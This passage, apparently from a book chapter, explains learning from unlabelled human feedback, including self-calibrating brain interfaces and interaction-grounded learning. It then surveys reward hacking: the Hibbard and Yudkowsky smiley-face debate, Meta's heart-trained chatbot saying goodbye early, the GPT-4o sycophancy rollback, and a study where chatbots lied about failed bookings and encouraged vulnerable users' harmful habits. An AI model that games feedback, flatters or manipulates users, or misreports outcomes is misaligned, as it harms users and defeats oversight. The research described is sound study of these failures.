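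Grizou and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped grid. A person wants the agent to reach the left end of the crossbar, but the agent knows only that the goal is one of the two ends. Suppose she hums at correct moves and clicks at incorrect ones.

| Move | Sound | Label if the goal is the left end | Label if the goal is the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the crossbar | Hum | Correct | Incorrect |
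| Right along the crossbar | Click | Incorrect | Correct |
| Up the trunk | Hum | Correct | Correct |
| Down the trunk | Click | Incorrect | Incorrect |

If the goal is the left end, every hum means "correct" and every click means "incorrect". If the goal is the right end, each sound would have to mean both "correct" and "incorrect", so the agent can reject that goal.

The agent needs to move along both the crossbar and the trunk. If it stays on the crossbar, the two goals give the sounds opposite but equally consistent meanings, as in the can and bottle example. Moving only along the trunk teaches it what the sounds mean but nothing about the goal. An agent that always heads for its current best guess rarely collects both kinds of evidence. In simulations, Grizou and colleagues got better results by sending the agent to places where the expected signal differed between the candidate goals.

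Real signals overlap more than a hum and a click do, so the program scores each goal by how predictable the signals become under its labels. It sets aside one signal, fits a classifier to the others, checks how well the classifier accounts for the missing one, and repeats this for every signal. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, write the score as a product over all signals eᵢ:

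score(goal) = Πᵢ Σₗ p(eᵢ | l, goal, other signals) × p(l | sᵢ, aᵢ, goal)

Here l is either "correct" or "incorrect". The last factor is the probability that the person meant l, given the goal, the state and the action. It allows for mistakes, which Grizou and colleagues assumed would affect 10% of the person's judgements. Their agent accepts a goal once its score is nine times that of every other goal. The agent then goes to that goal, treats the labels it implies as true, and uses them to learn the next goal faster.

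The method fails when every move that is correct for one possible goal is incorrect for the other. On a square grid, each step towards one corner is a step away from the opposite corner, so swapping both the goal corner and the meanings of the signals leaves the score unchanged. Iturrate and colleagues avoided this by giving their cursor a fifth action, which indicated that it had reached the goal. In the middle of the grid, that action is wrong whichever corner the person wants, so her response shows what "incorrect" looks like.

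Brain signals are stronger on average after errors than after correct actions, so if two goals fit equally well, the program favours the one whose "incorrect" signals are stronger. This tie-break depends on the researchers already knowing something about what the signals mean.

### Brain signals without calibration

Grizou and colleagues first tested their method on recorded error-related potentials, which normally require a calibration session. A cursor had to find a target square on a 5-by-5 grid. The first target the method identified was always correct. Decoders calibrated on 200 to 400 labelled examples, and not updated afterwards, got the first target right at most 76% of the time, even with the clearest recordings.

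In the live test by Iturrate and colleagues, eight people watched a cursor make 500 moves on such a grid over about 50 minutes. The researchers compared the results with simulations of a standard calibration using the same people's recordings.

| Average per person | No calibration, live | Standard calibration, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples needed | 0 | 202 |
| Moves before the first target, including calibration | 165 | 306 |
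| Correct targets in 500 moves | 6.88 | 3.97 |
| Wrong targets in 500 moves | 1.50 | 0.10 |

The uncalibrated cursor reached more targets, but about 18% of them were wrong, compared with 2% or 3% in the simulations. A 500-move session also favours the uncalibrated cursor, because calibration used up two-fifths of the session and left little time to benefit from it. Results varied widely between people. One person's cursor reached 16 correct targets and two wrong ones, while another's reached two of each.

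The method assumes that the person's signals keep the same meaning throughout. This seems to have been roughly true here, although the cursor's error rate could vary from about 80% when it moved at random to under 10%. Three of the eight people had previously done a standard calibration with a fixed error rate, and their brain responses looked much the same both times, but the researchers acknowledge that three people are too few to be sure. The person also can't change the target while the system is still identifying it.

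A designer can easily list 25 squares, but for the sorting arm at home, the list would have to include everything the owner might want. If her actual goal were missing, the arm could become confident in whichever wrong goal best fitted her signals.

### Interaction-grounded learning

In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) don't use a list of goals. They had in mind people such as locked-in patients, who may be conscious but unable to show what their brain signals mean. In each round, the agent sees a context x and chooses one of K actions. The action earns a reward r of 1 or 0, which is hidden from the agent. The agent receives only the feedback y, which could be a brain recording, a gesture or a sound. Credit assignment is already solved, because an action doesn't affect later contexts and the agent knows which action each piece of feedback belongs to.

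The agent learns a policy π and a decoder ψ, which turns feedback into a reward between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues maximise the difference between the decoded reward of the policy and that of random behaviour. If they maximised the policy's decoded reward alone, a decoder that output 1 for all feedback would get the highest score, whatever the policy did.

They assume that feedback depends on the context and action only through the hidden reward. Anything that earns a 1 draws the same range of reactions, and so does anything that earns a 0. The difference then splits into two factors:

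(V(π) − V(random)) × (E[ψ | r = 1] − E[ψ | r = 0])

V(π) is how often the policy earns the reward. The second factor, Δψ, measures how well the decoder separates good outcomes from bad. It is 1 for a perfect decoder and −1 for one that is always wrong.

The mirror-image solution, a policy that is always wrong paired with a backwards decoder, also gets a positive score here, because the product of two negative factors is positive. Suppose the arm chooses among ten objects and only one is right, so random grasps succeed 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while the mirror-image pair scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the agent picks the right pair. With only a can and a bottle, both pairs score 0.5, so the agent cannot tell which is right. The method therefore needs a second assumption, that random behaviour usually fails.

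Under these assumptions, Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, that grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many rounds. The bound also grows as Δψ shrinks. A decoder that is right 65% of the time about good and bad outcomes alike, similar to the best results for detecting failures from a new person's face, has a Δψ of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. If that were the best decoder available, the proof would hold only if random behaviour succeeded less than about 23% of the time. The arm would then need at least five objects to choose from, compared with three for a perfect decoder.

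In the experiment, the agent had to name handwritten digits. After a correct answer it saw a picture of a 1, and after a wrong answer a picture of a 0, without being told what either meant. From 60,000 examples it learned to name 82% of the digits correctly. An agent that saw the true reward reached 86%, and a program trained on labelled digits reached 91%.

Clustering the feedback pictures into two groups would also have solved this task, but Xie and colleagues show that clustering can fail. Suppose a correct answer brings a picture of one particular digit, say a 7, and a wrong answer brings one of the other nine at random. Random guessing among ten answers then produces all ten digits equally often, so an agent can't tell from the pictures alone which digit means "correct". It can work this out if it also considers the context and its own action, because only one digit becomes more common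 when it answers well.

### Do faces fit the assumption?

The digit pictures satisfied the independence assumption because the researchers generated them that way, but facial expressions don't satisfy it. The coffee robot's customers, for example, smiled at some errors and grimaced at others. The 2022 paper cites Cui and colleagues' work among the cases where the assumption is unnatural, since the agent acts first and its action influences the feedback.

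Breaking the assumption can make the agent learn the wrong task. Suppose the arm can sort the can, drop it, take a bottle or take a cup, and that only sorting the can earns a 1. Random behaviour succeeds 25% of the time, which is low enough. But the observer finds dropped cans funny, and smiles with these invented probabilities:

| Action | Hidden reward | Probability of a smile | Smiles above the random average of 0.425 |
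|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the can | 1 | 0.6 | +0.175 |
| Drop the can | 0 | 0.9 | +0.475 |
| Take the bottle | 0 | 0.1 | −0.325 |
| Take the cup | 0 | 0.1 | −0.325 |

The agent looks for the policy and decoder that differ most from random behaviour, so it interprets smiles as good and always drops the can. More data would only reinforce this interpretation.

For brain signals, Xie and colleagues suggest estimating how much of the recording the situation explains, subtracting it, and learning from what remains. Neuroscientists already use this correction, and it might remove a response to the arm's movement. It would be harder to apply to amusement, because the researcher would have to know how much of a smile comes from the comedy and how much from the person's judgement of the agent.

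### Letting the signal depend on more

The 2022 method lets feedback depend on the action as well as the reward. In its main example, a person thinks of a number, the agent displays a guess, and a brain scan picks up both the person's sight of the displayed number and their judgement of whether it matches. Xie and colleagues train a separate decoder for each action, jointly with a second function that predicts the reward from the context. Training pushes the two to agree on contexts and feedback that occurred together, and to disagree when the pairs are shuffled.

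With this method, a smile could mean "bad" after a drop and "good" after a delivery. But the agent can learn what feedback means after an action only if that action is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If dropping the can is always bad, the arm has no contrasting contexts to compare and can't work out what a smile after a drop means. The mirror-image interpretation, with good and bad swapped, also has to be ruled out separately for each action. To do that, the designer has to know a way of behaving that makes the action clearly wrong more often than right, or the reverse.

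Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning*, studied recommender systems, where a click can signal anything from pleasure to annoyance, depending on the user. Their version allows people to express themselves differently, but assumes that each person expresses satisfaction in the same way whatever she is shown.

Their program uses the person's identity and her feedback to guess which action it took. Suppose it shows a reader one of ten articles at random, so each has a probability of 0.1. She frowns in concentration at the one article she likes and ignores the other nine. A frown raises the probability of that article to 1, while no reaction raises the probability of each of the others to 1/9, or about 0.11. The program treats feedback as a sign of nonzero reward if it makes the action more than twice as likely as before.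 This rule works if people are indifferent to more than half of random recommendations.

The rule detects strong reactions but not whether they are good or bad. With only two levels of reward, the program treated anything rare as good, so it sometimes optimised for dislikes. Maghakian and colleagues added a third level, for dissatisfaction, and gave the program one signal known to be negative, such as a "dislike". They tested both versions on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The two-level version drew about 34% more dislikes than the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had designed by hand. The three-level version matched the existing system. In a separate comparison, it drew about 30% fewer dislikes than a policy that maximised clicks.

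The program learned what the other signals meant for each user, but someone still had to label one signal. Maghakian and colleagues add that no method can work if feedback can depend arbitrarily on both the person and the content; facial expressions seem to depend on both.

The two 2022 methods also assume that a perfect decoder exists, meaning that some function could recover the reward from every single piece of feedback, while the 2021 guarantee allows for a decoder that is sometimes wrong. A perfect decoder is plausible for a "dislike" button but not for a face, given how poorly people and software did at judging the Robotaxi recordings.

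*An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024) returns to the original independence assumption and looks for a better way to enforce it during training. In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024), Zhang, Luo and colleagues gave the first guarantee for feedback that differs between people. With a strict cutoff, like the rule of twice the probability, a tiny estimation error can make the reward completely wrong. They replaced the cutoff with a ramp, so that the estimated reward rises gradually from 0 to 1. The estimate can be too low for poor actions but is correct for the best one, so the policy that maximises it is still the best policy.

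### Several steps before the reaction

All these versions treat each action as a separate round, but a delivery by the sorting arm takes several steps. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks in which the person reacts once, at the end. Her reaction may depend on who she is and on the situation just before the last action. This is closer to how real facial reactions vary, but the method still excludes people who react differently to two equally bad final actions.

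The agent first learns to reach each possible final situation reliably. It then takes random last actions there, learns a decoder for that situation, and trains on the decoded rewards. In some situations every action is equally good or bad, so the agent can't infer the actions' reward from the feedback. The designer has to supply it, for example 0 for a conversation in which the program can only answer "I don't know".

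In a simulated three-step task, the feedback was the true reward for 70% of contexts and its opposite for the other 30%. The agent eventually earned the reward in about 70% of episodes, close to the best possible 72.9%. In a second test, it learned to book restaurants and films in two-turn dialogues and reached an average reward of 0.95 out of 1. The dialogues came from existing collections, and a language model wrote the wrong options.

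Spoken or written comments could reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) shows that in some tasks an agent can learn exponentially faster from rich comments than from rewards, even if it never sees a reward. However, according to the 2026 paper, this guarantee assumes that the agent can reliably verify what a comment implies.

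### Labels or assumptions

An unlabelled method avoids the work of collecting labelled reactions and can adapt to one person's habits, but it may need far more interaction. The simulated three-step task ran for 40,000 episodes. If the sorting arm needed as many and each delivery took 15 seconds, someone would have to watch it for about 167 hours. The brain-controlled cursor found its first target after 165 moves largely because there were only 25 possible goals.

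Mistakes are also harder to detect without labels. A researcher can test a mapping learned from labels on new labelled events and discover that it barely beats guessing. If an agent without labels has settled on the reversed interpretation, with good and bad swapped, its decoded reward will rise as its behaviour gets worse. Its own data can't reveal the mistake because they fit both interpretations.

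A few labels can help a lot, because they only have to rule out the mirror image. If the observer once tells the arm that a hum means "good", the can-and-bottle problem disappears. Iturrate and colleagues suggest a few minutes of ordinary calibration before their method takes over, which might help the participants whose signals it labelled less accurately. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) describes a robot that uses a predefined reward and evaluative feedback to work out what a person's instructions mean. The instructions sped up its learning even though nobody had told it what they meant.

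One label would not be enough for a face, because a smile at a dropped can and a smile at a sorted can need separate labels. The interaction-grounded learning experiments described here used pictures, brain scans, clicks and text, so they don't show how many labels an agent would need to learn from someone's spontaneous expressions.

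## When the agent learns to produce the signal instead of doing the task

Even an agent that has learned correctly what a person's signals mean can go wrong when it trains to get more of them. Suppose the sorting arm's owner reacts to its behaviour with these invented probabilities:

| Behaviour | Share of actions before training | Probability of a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the can | 60% | 0.7 |
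| Taking the wrong object | 39% | 0.2 |
| Waving the can about | 1% | 0.9 |

A robot arm that is supposed to sort cans but trains on a woman's smiles will end up only waving the can, because waving earns the most smiles. She will then smile 90% of the time, up from 51%, although no cans reach the bin. A researcher who checked recordings from before training would still conclude that smiles are a good measure of success, because 83% of her smiles in them follow a correctly sorted can.

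Her reactions and the software are the same as before, but training made the arm repeat the one behaviour for which a smile was misleading. That behaviour had been too rare to affect the original figures.

An agent can obtain a signal it doesn't deserve by:

- exploiting an error in the decoder, for example by holding up a magazine with a smiling face on the cover, which the software counts as a smile;
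- pleasing the person without doing the task, as when the arm waves the can and she really does smile;
- changing the person, for example by bringing her bottles for so long that she stops caring about the cans and starts to smile at bottles.

A better decoder would help only with the magazine. Someone who counted the cans in the bin would notice the waving. But once the owner's wishes have changed, she would tell anyone who asked that the bottles are fine. (Fido's pacing up and down for biscuits is a separate problem, because his owner means every biscuit she gives him.)

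### Hibbard's proposal

An early argument about this problem also concerned smiles. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) asked how people could live safely with the far more intelligent machines he expected within about 100 years. He thought laws such as Isaac Asimov's, which forbid a robot to injure a human, would fail because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes.

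He proposed giving the machines values instead. First, fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness rewarded their behaviour and unhappiness punished it. EMPATHIC has the same two stages on a much smaller scale.

Hibbard wanted a machine that would learn to predict people's future happiness as well as count their smiles, and its values could include measures such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing those values to a single number like average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He also suggested rewarding machines when people want their company, so that the machines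 would try to be attractive without forcing themselves on anyone. Chatbot companies now measure something similar when they track how many users come back.

### The smiley-face objection

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used this proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category (quoted in Hibbard, 2006, *Reply to AIRisk*). If so, a superintelligence with that network as its values might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

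Hibbard (2006) replied by email (*Re: Two draft papers*) with three objections. First, Yudkowsky had illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army's neural networks, but Hibbard had never proposed using networks like those. Second, anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which would not mistake a smiley face for a person. Third, Hibbard had already revised the idea in a 2004 paper. There, one set of learning processes would continually relearn how to recognise people and their happiness, guided by whether the people it currently recognised agreed. Another set would learn how to behave, with happiness as its reward.

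Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day that the problem affects supervised learning in general, and that Hibbard had not described any algorithm that avoids it. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can label one "not a smile". By the time it can make them, a vast number of smiley faces would outweigh people's frowns. He saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 proposals.

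In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face. In a later email in the same thread, he objected that Yudkowsky's examples failed for trivial reasons and did not demonstrate a general problem.

The contradiction disappears if the machine's knowledge and its values are separate. A machine could know that a smiley face isn't a person and still have a fixed reward that counts it as a smile. *Reply to AIRisk* itself describes reinforcement learning as separating a machine's motives from its means. In the 2001 design, the motives come from a recogniser that simpler machines learned earlier, so the superintelligence's greater knowledge wouldn't automatically correct them.

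Hibbard was right, though, that the smiley face is an easy case. Once someone has thought of it, engineers can add smiley faces to the training data as negative examples. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can think of every such case in advance. His essay *Magical Categories* (2008) illustrates this with an Army story that he says may not be true. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 without, and it classified another 100 photographs perfectly. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new photographs. All the tank photographs had come from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

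The essay also gives a general reason why examples can't settle what a category means. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. The number of ways to divide them into smiles and everything else is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Any practical set of labelled photographs fits an enormous number of these divisions, and which one the machine adopts depends on its learning algorithm. A recogniser could therefore classify all its training examples correctly and still count smiley faces as smiles, though the count doesn't show how likely a particular recogniser is to do so.

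### The permanent smile

Yudkowsky also argues that the machine could go wrong without any decoder error, even if its idea of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. A more powerful machine could wire people's faces into a permanent smile. Hibbard's point about recognition accuracy doesn't help here, because the machine has changed the person and the decoder has read the expression correctly.

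Recognising happiness instead of smiles, as Hibbard intended, would help, because a good enough recogniser might notice that someone whose face is wired to smile is miserable. But the machine could then change her brain to make her happy whatever happened to her. Hibbard's own warning about the deaths of unhappy people describes a similar problem, since the machine can raise average happiness by removing them.

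The 2004 revision is meant to keep the decoder from going out of date as the world changes. It could help if people noticed a new kind of mistake and objected. But it also makes people's agreement part of the definition of happiness, which gives the machine another reason to influence them. Yudkowsky replied that even if the revised design worked, the machine would mass-produce things that resembled approving programmers. In that case, the decoder would be mistaking those things for people.

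Hibbard kept working on the problem, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his list of his own writings. In May 2012, he published a paper on *wireheading*, in which an agent deludes itself to get a high reward. He proposed defining the agent's goals in terms of its model of the world, so that it would give self-delusion a low value. This could stop a machine from faking its own camera input, but a wired smile would still be a real event in its model. That September he published a note called *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, and in December he became a research associate at Yudkowsky's institute.

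Neither of them discussed pleasing people without doing the task, because in Hibbard's proposal making people happy was the task. A chatbot is also supposed to give correct and useful answers, so it can please its users and still fail at its task.

### Training a chatbot on hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the chatbot to earn more of these hearts, which they call implicit feedback. Users add the hearts deliberately, but someone who ends a conversation with one is probably being friendly, not trying to train a model.

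Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. Han and colleagues chose the heart over the thumbs-up partly because it better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

P[Love] is a reward model trained to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart, given up to ten turns of the conversation. Its training set had a million examples, chosen so that 10% were replies with hearts. Every other reply was labeled 0, a negative example, whether the user had disliked it or had liked it without reacting.

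To test the model, Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated strongly (0.95) with how many hearts real users had given each version, but none of the ten had been trained directly on hearts. Like the 83% figure for the sorting arm, this correlation shows that the measure worked for ordinary behaviour, but doesn't guarantee that it would stay accurate once an agent was trained on it.

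They then trained a 70-billion-parameter language model with P[Love] and two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both based on expert annotators' judgements. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest score. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to P[Love], and each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

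| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is clear, but the smaller one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 18.7%. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, but one user can send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

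Training on hearts mostly changed the chatbot's tone. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

The version with the highest weight also began to say goodbye for no reason. When a user sent gibberish several times in a row, it wished them well and said "bye" after each message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

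The early goodbyes look like the result of a mistake in credit assignment. A heart on the last message may be thanks for the whole conversation, but P[Love] credits it to the goodbye, and the chatbot exploits that error in the decoder by saying goodbye too early. The cheerful tone seems more like pleasing people without doing the task better, since real users gave more hearts to versions that scored lower on helpfulness. The live test doesn't show how many of the extra hearts came from the goodbyes and how many from the tone.

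### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure with similar feedback. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The update made the chatbot *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the chatbot flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

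The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they can favour agreeable replies. The company believes that this signal and other changes, including to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

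OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It had tested the changes individually and each had looked beneficial, so the thumbs ratings were probably one of several causes. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the ratings contributed. Han and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of the effect of user reactions because it varied only the weight on hearts.

OpenAI's review before release did not stop the update. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. In such user trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A chatbot that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well on at least some of these measures, so the trial was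 a poor check on a model partly trained for approval.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Average approval can also hide behaviour that harms only a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a language model. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those with good ratings and fewer like those with bad ones.

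The users appeared in four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy talk, they described a temptation, such as drug use, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it.
- In booking assistance, they asked for something like a flight. The booking tool always failed, but the users couldn't see this.
- In advice about actions, they were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. If they did it, they had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot's later messages higher.
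- In political questions, they rewarded agreement with their opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. These responses pleased users without helping them. In the advice conversations, the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers so that more users would take up the harmful behaviour and then give it better ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice set-up is unrealistic. They found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

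At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made most therapy users give sensible ratings and left only 2% who would reward the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits. The chatbot learned to identify this minority from their background descriptions, which suggested that they were gullible or dependent on it. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could still tell the groups apart when the descriptions didn't say that anyone was gullible.

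Treating even a small group of vulnerable users differently can raise average approval. Suppose that 90% of vulnerable users approve of encouragement and 30% of honest advice, while 80% of other users approve of honest advice and 5% of encouragement. If vulnerable users make up 2% of the total, giving everyone honest advice earns approval from 79.0% of users, and giving everyone encouragement earns 6.7%. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving the rest honest advice earns 80.2%, which a company that looked at the average would see as a slight improvement.

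Standard tests may not reveal the problem either. The manipulative chatbots often did no worse than before training on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots' scores were the same as the original model's.

The experiments show that a model can learn to identify such users if they exist and can be recognized from their messages. They don't measure how many real people would thank a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough for the results to matter, and that a test with real users would be expensive and might be unethical. They also cite a concurrent user study in which training on human ratings led models to mislead people about whether the models' answers were correct.

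### Using the next message as feedback

Most replies get no heart or thumbs rating, but if the user continues the conversation, her next message gives some indication of how it is going. Han and colleagues suggest that a company could use the sentiment of that message, whether the user continues at all, or whether she returns the next day. They did not train a chatbot on any of these signals. They cite two earlier projects, JUICER and BlenderBot 3x, whose developers combined users' ratings with optional written criticism to correct poor replies.

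A written message can explain what was wrong, unlike a heart reaction. If a user writes "No, I meant the Friday flight," the chatbot can learn that it chose the wrong day. Software that reduces the message to positive or negative sentiment loses this information.

Sentiment is also a noisy guide to quality. A user may write angrily about a cancelled flight even though the answer was good. "Thanks" can mean that the answer solved her problem or that she has politely given up. If she rephrases her question, the reply may have failed, or it may have helped her work out what she wanted to know. Her silence is also ambiguous, just as it is when a trainer gives no feedback.

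Different signals would also train different habits. Han and colleagues' chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, because hearts tend to come at the end of a conversation. A reward for keeping the user talking would probably lead to unnecessary questions instead. Neither signal would expose a lie that the user believed. For example, a user who thinks her flight is booked will write a cheerful follow-up even if it isn't.

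### Countermeasures

The simplest limit is to give users' reactions less weight. With a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues kept more of the chatbot's helpfulness and saw no repeated goodbyes, but the share of replies with "bye" still nearly tripled. All the versions had a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but this alone did not prevent the goodbyes.

Adding a helpfulness reward may have worked poorly because each reward model had its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model apparently didn't score replies to P[Love]'s prompts, so it couldn't penalize a pointless goodbye there. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the same reply also scores well on helpfulness. This would allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation and discourage it elsewhere, but they haven't tested it.

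P[Love] sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing a dangerous request, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. The researchers also tried filtering out the unsafe examples, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the total, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve scores on the standard tests, which could make a harmful chatbot look safe.

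They had more success when a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best. In booking assistance, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising this subtler manipulation.

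Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not help either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Paid raters outside the conversation have an advantage over users because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate its answer, so it can't adapt its manipulation to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Human experts can also notice problems that nobody has written a test for, as some of OpenAI's testers did, but this helps only if the company acts on their warnings. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It did not report how well these changes worked.

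It also helps to judge the result with a different signal from the one used in training. For example, sketches from the drawing program that learned from smiles were compared in a side-by-side test. Meta's helpfulness scores provided a similar check, since the version with a weight of 0.3 would have looked best on hearts alone.

OpenAI also said that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user who arrives at the airport without a ticket will lower her rating, so later feedback should discourage lies of that kind. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users return, are harder to predict from individual replies. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve, although their attempts with up to ten steps were too unstable to show this. Later feedback also doesn't help if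 the chatbot has changed what the user wants. Someone who took up smoking on its advice and enjoys it may still give that advice a thumbs-up a month later.
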